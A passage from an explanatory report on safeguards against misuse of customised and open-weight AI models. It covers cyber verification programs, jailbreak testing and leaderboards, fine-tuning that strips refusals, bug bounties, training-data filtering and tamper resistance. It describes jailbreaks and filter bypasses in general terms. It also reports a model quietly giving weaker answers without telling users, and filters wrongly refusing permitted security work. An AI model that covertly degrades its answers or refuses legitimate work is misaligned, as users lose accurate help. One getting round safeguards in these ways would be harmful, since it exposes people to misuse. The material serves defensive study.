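In the current version for Fable models, flagged security requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic notifies the user and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The filter checks everything that Fable reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Companies that build on the API must configure the switch themselves; until they do, their users get no answer to a flagged request. To deter coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology filter stops before any output, so a toxicologist may be charged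 for a legitimate request that the filter stopped by mistake.

Anthropic at first hid one kind of intervention from users. Fable 5's system card, the safety document published with the model, disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development (Fortune, 2026). Researchers objected because they might rely on an answer without knowing it had been deliberately weakened. Within days, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). Honest users need a visible notice to judge the answer, even if it also gives attackers some help.

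Asking the user for more context is easy and sometimes leads them to admit bad intent, but it rarely establishes what they intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone preparing to attack it. A model can avoid this problem in some cases by offering a safer substitute. In one demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard model declined to write an attack on a published flaw and offered tools for checking whether a system had the flaw.

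The provider can also allow the answer and review it later. Slower, more powerful classifiers can do the review because no user is waiting. Anthropic expects that an untrained person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a review the next day could still interrupt the project. That review would be too late to stop a poisoner who needed only one dose. Later review also requires the provider to keep the conversations, which some customers refuse to allow.

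### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

A stranger's claim in a chat is easy to fake, but a provider can check a customer's claims once and apply the result to the whole account. In the calibration formula, successful vetting lowers *b*. If the harmful share is 1 in 100,000 for vetted chemists instead of 1 in 1,000, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of 0.009% instead of 0.9%. Vetting would therefore move the same exchange from well above the illustrative nerve-agent threshold of 0.01% to just below it, and the filter would allow it.

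Providers have taken this furthest for hacking. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, Anthropic acknowledges that its general models "block most cyber work", because the skills used to find and fix a flaw can also be used to exploit it. The program relaxes those blocks for approved customers. The expansion merged it with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations access to the Claude Mythos models, and created three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

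| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unblocks | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, and individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | In-house and government red teams, security testing firms | Authorised attacks on systems, development of exploits and offensive tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
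| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | High-risk testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants for the higher tiers can use a lower tier they qualify for while they wait.

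In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* that real-time blocks still stop red teams from actions such as deploying ransomware. The program changes only the cybersecurity filters, so a member who asks about toxicology faces the same biology filter as everyone else.

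Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. A planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

Anthropic tested the effect with CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 multistage hacking challenges that Claude Opus 5.5 attempted five times each. Pogorelec reports that without program access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The tasks are offensive, so Anthropic probably intended the defensive tier to block most attempts. The test doesn't measure how often the filters interrupt a defender's ordinary work.

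An exemption also covers only the member's own work. Security companies need separate approval to use it for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Without that restriction, one exempt company that builds on a model could pass its exemption to thousands of unvetted users.

### OpenAI's program and exemptions from weapons filters

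OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Access. Its Blue tier is for most defensive work, such as malware analysis and checking patches. The Red tier adds advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and gives access to models trained for them.

Removing a filter can achieve little when the model itself still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removed the external filters. Nearly all the remaining refusals therefore came from the model's training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is not meant for most of this work, so the 2.0% doesn't measure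 its value to an ordinary security team.

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions on who gets access. In April, when only about 40 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to make its tools more widely available. Now an independent researcher can apply to use Anthropic's Mythos models with Defense Access. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards in place on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits standard access to internal work. That access does not include zero data retention by default, and even approved users have to switch on the relaxed safeguards.

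Exemptions from weapons filters came earlier and were simpler, and Anthropic described no tiers for them. By May 2025, it was already letting some customers use models without the real-time weapons classifiers if their business required it. Staff vetted each customer by hand, checking that the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. For Fable models, Anthropic says only that it plans to consider ways to open access for dual-use biology research, so a toxicology firm has a less certain route to an exemption than a penetration tester does.

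### Objections to vetting

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) argues angrily against vetting. The writer, a product engineer, asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a project they controlled. It found one that was easy to fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work, and the engineer finished it with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, notes that this is one person's experience and that the post doesn't identify the Claude model. But Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits security research on one's own systems, so the filter seems to have stopped work that the policy allows.

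One complaint in the post is delay. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promised a reply within seven business days, and the target for Defense Access is now two. That is still a long wait for a company that is under attack and has never applied. Companies that expect to need an exemption should apply early, and providers could review emergencies first.

The engineer also resents having to show an identity document, since nobody needs one to buy a kitchen knife. That comparison is weak, because a model can help one person attack thousands of computers. Banking is a closer comparison, and *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security tester's account, likens the program to the checks that banks must make on their customers. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026), who gave Anthropic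 photo identification and links to public work, supports the restriction and would have been more worried if there had been no restriction.

Data retention is a more serious objection. Security work exposes a company's source code and unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to a thief. Some independent evaluators withheld their test prompts from Fable 5 because Anthropic kept them for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. That would address much of the objection for eligible organisations, but individuals still have to trust Anthropic with their data.

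Vetting favours people who already have credentials. Independent researchers cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify only if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and shows evidence of recent work. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, which may count against some firms simply because of where they are based.

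Providers can help some excluded users by giving them the results of a restricted model without direct access to it. In Claude Security, for example, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested fixes, but cannot prompt Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. This arrangement suits a company that wants its code repaired, but not a researcher who needs to investigate an unusual flaw.

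An exempt account is also worth more to a thief. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication for Defense Access and currently limits API keys to seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop allowing long-lived keys. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September. Short-lived keys are good protection against someone who needs months of help with a biological weapon, but a hacker could do a lot of damage in a week, so the provider has to keep monitoring exempt accounts and leave some filters on.

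Those remaining filters have to work, because vetting can also approve the wrong person. The security tester who made the banking comparison was approved in April after a few days, said the check "wasn't exactly robust", and reported that the model still produced material the program prohibited. Anthropic has since introduced the three tiers and their separate requirements, so the tester's experience doesn't show how well the present system works.

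Finally, critics argue that criminals will use open-weight models with no safeguards, so the restrictions mainly hinder defenders. OpenAI expected capable open-weight models when it launched its program, and wanted defenders to have strong tools first. Anthropic describes restricted access as a window in which defenders can fix flaws before attackers get similar models. This case for restricting access holds only while the restricted models can do something important that the open ones cannot. As that gap closes, blocking a request prevents less harm, so *H* falls and the provider should raise its threshold or admit more people.

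## Testing the whole system and responding to failures

A model, its filter and its blocking threshold can each pass a separate test and still fail together, so a provider has to test the whole customised system. It also needs a plan for the failures that testing misses, because outside testers keep finding ways past filters that looked strong at release.

### Four versions of one system

The most informative test is to send the same requests to four versions of the system: the original model and the tuned model, each with and without the filter. Suppose the insurer from earlier sections has tuned a model on claims notes, which its staff write in shorthand. Testers prepare 400 harmful requests, 300 in plain English and 100 in the shorthand, and 400 harmless requests from the insurer's daily work. All the figures in this table are invented.

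| Version | Harmful answers, plain English (of 300) | Harmful answers, shorthand (of 100) | All harmful answers (of 400) | Harmless requests refused or blocked (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no filter | 6 | 6 | 12 (3%) | 8 (2%) |
| Original, with filter | 0 | 2 | 2 (0.5%) | 12 (3%) |
| Tuned, no filter | 20 | 60 | 80 (20%) | 4 (1%) |
| Tuned, with filter | 1 | 18 | 19 (4.75%) | 40 (10%) |

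Testing only the original model with its filter would give a reassuring 0.5%, while testing only the finished product would give 4.75% without showing what to fix. The four rows together show that fine-tuning weakened refusals, mostly in shorthand, and that the filter stopped 19 of the 20 harmful answers in plain English but only 42 of the 60 in shorthand. Both layers therefore need training examples in shorthand. The last column also supports this, since the filter adds 4 wrongful blocks on the original model and 36 on the tuned one.

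It is tempting to test the layers separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the testers give the filter one harmful answer to each of the 400 requests, and it misses 15 in plain English and 30 in shorthand, or 11.25%. Multiplying by the tuned model's 20% predicts that 2.25% of requests, or 9, will get a harmful answer. The real number is 19. Multiplication works only if the two layers fail independently, and here both are weak on shorthand. The correct rule is

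P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model failed).

The second factor is 19/80, or 23.75%, and the provider can measure it only on harmful answers that the tuned model writes. An attacker who noticed the overlap would use only shorthand and succeed 18% of the time.

The provider can fill in two rows from one set of answers by having the filter record its verdicts without blocking anything. This doesn't work when attackers change their approach after being blocked, so those tests need the filter switched on.

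### How much a safety score moves by chance

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the tester runs it only once. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They repeated each job five times with a different random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They tested 150 tuned versions, including copies saved during training and those from a control experiment, on 440 harmful requests.

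Fine-tuning on the two datasets made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, although the data and settings were identical. A higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, raised Llama's average harmful rate but had no clear effect on Mistral. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one tuned model could have concluded that a higher temperature lowered the rate. One tuned Llama model refused to write racist abuse on one attempt and wrote it on another.

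In the control experiment, a Llama model trained on its own answers to the same questions lost much less safety. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from the training process itself.

When the researchers repeated the same test on the same model, the results also varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A single run may therefore not be enough to test a fine-tuned model, even if it was enough for the original.

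Fraser and colleagues used five runs and set no minimum, but their worst case allows a rough calculation. If five results span 9 percentage points, their standard deviation *σ* is probably about 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points between two tuning methods, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*d*²

runs of each method, and slightly more when *n* is small. With *σ* = 4, that means about 10 runs each for a 5-point difference and 28 for a 3-point one. Five runs each would reliably reveal only a gap of about 8 points. Most comparisons vary less than this worst case, but a defence that beats its rival by a point or two in a single run has not shown much.

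A provider about to release one particular model needs to test repeated answers from that model, but does not need to repeat the training. If the customer later retrains on the same file, the result is a new model and needs its own test.

Usually only the provider can complete all four rows of the table. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the tuned models fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during training or use, but they couldn't tell which from outside.

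The grader adds errors of its own. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their automated grader against 600 answers that people had labelled. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. If the true harmful rate is *h*, such a grader reports

0.764*h* + 0.023(1 − *h*).

A reported failure rate of 20% would then mean a true rate of about 24%. A reported rate of 4.75% would mean a true rate of about 3.3%, and nearly half of the reported failures would be grading errors. When failures are rare, people should read every reported failure.

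### Fixed, adaptive and human tests

A fixed test set contains the same requests every time. It takes little effort to rerun after each filter update, and it suits the comparison of four versions. It becomes less useful as developers train on those requests or similar ones, because a good score may then reflect familiarity with them.

Automated adaptive testing uses software that chooses each new attempt based on the system's last response. This imitates a determined attacker more closely, although the result depends on the software and the number of attempts allowed. Paid human testers, such as those who spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's 2026 filter, can find weaknesses that nobody thought to program a tool to look for. Human testing is slow and expensive, and a failure to find weaknesses means little if the testers lacked skill or a reason to try hard.

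The largest recent outside comparison is closer to a fixed test. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues, who work with the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, ran 1,500 prepared combinations of known jailbreak techniques against four commercial models. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. The table also includes the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, taken from the group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

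| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-chosen (of 500) | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The gap between the models is far too large to be chance. The zeros are harder to interpret, because no successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The tools could produce over 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 could still work. The result does support the narrower claim that someone drawing combinations at random would probably need hundreds of attempts to succeed. It doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which the researchers left out.

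The grader probably also made some of the counts too low. It missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

Other testers did break one of the two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. They published this five days after FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, announced that its own testing had not broken the model.

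The effort needed to jailbreak a system is a better measure of its safeguards than a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes for one model to over 7 hours for another released six months later. Safeguards on other subjects were often much easier to break, and more capable models were not noticeably better protected. The institute also warns that access to a fine-tuning API may add weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate.

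Estimates of how many hours of expert effort a jailbreak takes can also become outdated suddenly. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A report of "no universal jailbreak found" should therefore state who tried, for how long, with what tools, on which version, and what would have counted as success. For a customised model, the version tested has to be the tuned one. None of the results in this part of the section come from a customer's tuned model.

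### From test results to a release decision

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process that providers can adapt. The provider first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it expects. It then lists the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that maintain the others. Next, it gathers evidence, with help from third parties, and schedules regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the schedule together justify release. Writing down the requirement before testing matters most, because a provider that sees the results first can choose a standard to fit them.

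The guidance leaves open how many hours of resistance are enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest how a hypothetical developer worried about amateurs causing large-scale harm could decide.

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each tester has completed as the hours pass.
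2. The developer doesn't ban testers during this work, because constant bans would make the results erratic. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how long a banned user would need to get a new account. If a tester spends 20 hours and earns three bans that cost 5 hours each, the total is 35 hours.
3. The developer estimates how the extra hours would affect real attackers. In its simplest form, the expected number of successful attacks is

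 *R* = *N* ∫ *w*(*t*) *s*(*t*) d*t*,

 where *N* is the number of people who try, *w*(*t*) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and *s*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*.
4. It calculates *R* with and without the AI system. The difference is the risk that the system adds, and the developer releases it only if that is below a limit fixed in advance.

The testers' hours are measured, but *N* and *w*(*t*) rest largely on expert judgement, so the final number is much less certain than the measured hours. An insurer hardly needs to calculate the integral, but when there is a possible weapons risk, calculating it at least means the developer has to write down assumptions that others can challenge.

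As Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score. The provider therefore also needs to set a limit on wrongful refusals as a condition of release, and to measure them on the customer's own work, including legitimate questions that sound alarming. With 400 harmless requests, the provider can measure a 10% refusal rate to within about 3 percentage points.

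Refusals disrupt users' work more than that rate suggests, because one task often takes several requests. If each request has an independent 10% chance of being refused, a claims handler who makes ten requests has about a 65% chance of at least one refusal. At 1% per request, the chance is about 10%.

A provider may still choose to launch with a filter that blocks too much. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology filter, because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This can be a fair choice if the provider tells customers in advance and keeps measuring how much the filter harms their work.

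### When a failure appears after release

Fable 5 also shows that safeguards can fail soon after passing extensive tests. According to Anthropic, government bodies, outside organisations and its own staff spent a combined thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

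Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the filter handles variations of the technique. After a repair like this, a provider should test new variations and rerun the harmless requests.

Anthropic considers the original failure minor. It says less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in the report. The company is defending its own product, but other researchers could check that claim. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks they work for, how much effort they take, and how easily others can find them.

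A provider can use a scale like this to decide its responses in advance. For the insurer's model, one odd answer that nobody can reproduce might only go into the test set. A phrase that any user could copy to get help with fraud would justify a stricter filter the same day. If the model refused far fewer harmful requests across many subjects, the provider should withdraw the tuned model and send its traffic to the original. The insurer would lose some accuracy and its preferred format, so it should keep a tested system prompt ready for the original model.

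Suspicious accounts need a graded response too. Clymer and colleagues describe a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, with human review and a report to the authorities in the worst cases. On a customised product, the account belongs to the customer, so the logs should identify individual end users. Otherwise, the provider might suspend an insurer's entire account because of one person.

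Providers can also flag people who are testing for safety. OpenAI warned Fraser and colleagues that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions about promoting political beliefs. They couldn't resolve the problem before their deadline, so they dropped those questions. Customers should arrange safety tests with the provider beforehand.

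### Paying outsiders to find failures

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a filter it had not yet deployed. In 2026 it added a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, without payment. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support such programmes but warn, according to Professional Security, that a company without sound internal processes may mishandle the reports.

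Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they run. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

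Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to the terms of the weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require researchers to maintain secrecy even after a fix and let each company grade reports by unpublished criteria. Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works, but permanent secrecy is harder to defend because it can stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix, and want an independent body to receive reports and alert every affected developer.

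A company that builds on a customised model should offer its own reporting channel, because its users will probably complain to it first. The company then has to pass these reports to the model's provider, since only the provider can retrain the filter.

### Customers who forbid stored conversations

Reviewing accounts and retraining filters require records of past exchanges, which some hospitals, banks and law firms can't allow a provider to keep. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and a filter that checks one exchange and then discards it would miss the pattern.

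Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed different compromises. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a planned system in which customers hold the stored data and automated monitoring sends flags to their own staff for review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, but OpenAI also receives the type and severity of each risk, without the text, and may restrict the customer on that basis.

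Anthropic's design suits a bank worried about stolen passwords or a dishonest employee. If the flags go only to the customer, it is much weaker when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's design lets the provider act, but it would be acting on conversations that none of its staff had read. A wrongly flagged toxicology firm might have to hand over confidential text to clear itself. Under either system, the provider loses the examples it would normally use to correct its filters, unless customers volunteer them.

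Fine-tuning makes the conflict worse. OpenAI lets approved customers send ordinary chat requests without retention, but it keeps even their fine-tuning data until they delete it. A hospital that cannot accept this could train on invented records or tune an open-weight model on its own machines.

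## When the customer holds the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, including a hospital or a poisoner, can choose whether to use any filter. The developer's influence is mostly limited to what it did before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, making the weights harder to tamper with, and testing how dangerous someone could make the model.

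### What a download takes away

A developer can ship an output filter with the weights, but the customer doesn't have to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters valuable to release and trivial to disable. They are valuable because most customers are honest, and a company that puts a chatbot on its website has good reasons to keep the filter on. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) advises companies that use its open model to add input and output filters, request limits and monitoring.

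A customer who holds a model's weights can use fine-tuning to remove its trained refusals. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while preserving most of the model's general ability. Someone who wants a model without refusals may not have to train it, because others have already published thousands of modified versions.

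The developer also can't withdraw a model once customers have its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report was receiving over 3 million downloads a month. Deleting the official copy makes a model harder to find, but other copies survive. The *Inkling* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, offers a copy of Thinking Machines' model from someone unconnected to the company.

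### One model, hosted and downloaded

Thinking Machines lets customers tune the same model on its servers or download the weights, which makes the two options easy to compare. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, became generally available in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Customers supply the data and control the training procedure, and the company runs the computers. On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that customers can tune on Tinker or download. The smaller Inkling-Small followed on 30 July, according to the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

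| Control | Inkling on Tinker | Inkling after download |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | The company may monitor data and use, but has not promised to | The company sees nothing |
| Output filter | The company can impose one | The user decides |
| Cutting off a user | The company can suspend an account immediately | Impossible |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | The company can replace or remove it | Existing copies keep working |
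| The model's own refusals | The customer can weaken them by fine-tuning | The user can weaken them by any method |
| Usage rules | The company can enforce them by suspension | The company has to identify the offender and take legal action |

In 2024, Stanford HAI argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open model than people assumed. This is true of refusals, which customers can weaken in both cases. The systems as a whole differ more in risk if the company hosting the closed model uses its other controls, such as filtering and monitoring. If it does neither, most of that difference disappears.

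Many companies that choose Inkling will not run it themselves. The full version needs at least 2 terabytes of memory across its processors, which means 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. Most small firms would rent access from a hosting company, which can still apply filters. Smaller models need much less memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

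Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to the downloaded weights and to any modified version, and makes companies responsible for what their users do. It prohibits help with weapons, fraud and many other harms. It also prohibits fully automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including decisions about insurance. The insurer from earlier sections could therefore tune Inkling to draft claims letters, but not to reject claims without human involvement.

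The policy also prohibits disabling safeguards to produce banned content. This wording seems to allow a researcher to remove a model's refusals in order to study them. It is less clear how the policy binds someone who downloads an independent copy of the model and never sees the policy, especially since Thinking Machines released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

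European law assigns responsibility partly by computing power. Under the EU AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider of that model, with duties such as documenting it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. A company that exceeds it takes on a provider's duties for the changes it made. Otherwise the original developer remains the model's provider, though a company that builds a product on the model may have separate duties for that product. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risk. The Commission calls these thresholds indicative and may revise them.

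Few customers will come near the threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so the threshold of a third would be about 700,000, whereas a customer can fine-tune a small model in a few dozen. The threshold also measures computation rather than danger, so someone can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon and stay far below it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

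A developer that can't rely on refusals can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of this approach, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on data without material related to biological weapons.

1. A language model read 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology and extracted a list of characteristic terms.
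2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two, which was more than 90% of them.
3. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the rest, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.
4. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and returned the harmless ones, so that only 4.96% of that stage's documents were lost.

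The filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, because choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not clearly fall.

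Before any tampering, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training to scramble how the model processes harmful material. When the researchers trained the models further, even harmless text from Wikipedia quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also substantially resisted further training directly on the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

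Three hundred million tokens isn't much training data. The models originally learned from 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many, and each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two processors. Anyone who can do that can probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get than computing time, since developing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

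A filtered model can also use information that someone else supplies. When researchers included a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. An attacker who can find the right paper may gain little from a model that only repeats it, although a model might still help by explaining it. The provider of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by offering everyone the filtered model and giving vetted biologists a database of the missing material.

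Filtering training data seems to work much better for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, and that those facts appear in a small share of documents. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so there is no comparable set of documents to remove.

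Filtering also can't help much when a legitimate customer needs the same knowledge as an attacker, as with sedative doses or software flaws. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for large models. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. One likely reason is that halving the data on a subject leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document that mentioned theirs. But larger models may also learn more from what remains, and a capable model might work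 out some missing facts by reasoning. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size, so tests on them can't settle the question.

### Training weights to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that already has the dangerous ability. In general terms, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*L*_keep(*θ*) + *λ* × average over *A* of *L*_harm(*A*(*θ*)).

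*L*_keep is the model's error on ordinary tasks. *A* is a simulated tampering attempt, and *A*(*θ*) is the set of weights it would produce. *L*_harm is high when the tampered model gives harmful help, and *λ* sets how much the developer prioritises preventing this over ordinary performance. Training repeatedly simulates an attempt on a copy of the model, measures how well it worked, and adjusts the original so that the same attempt would work less well. TAR is the best-known method of this kind.

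Training can simulate only a few short attacks, but a real attacker can try something different or continue for longer. Casper and colleagues note that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best result to hold up when other researchers tested it is only several hundred training steps. Part of the gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples make 625 steps if each step uses 16 examples.

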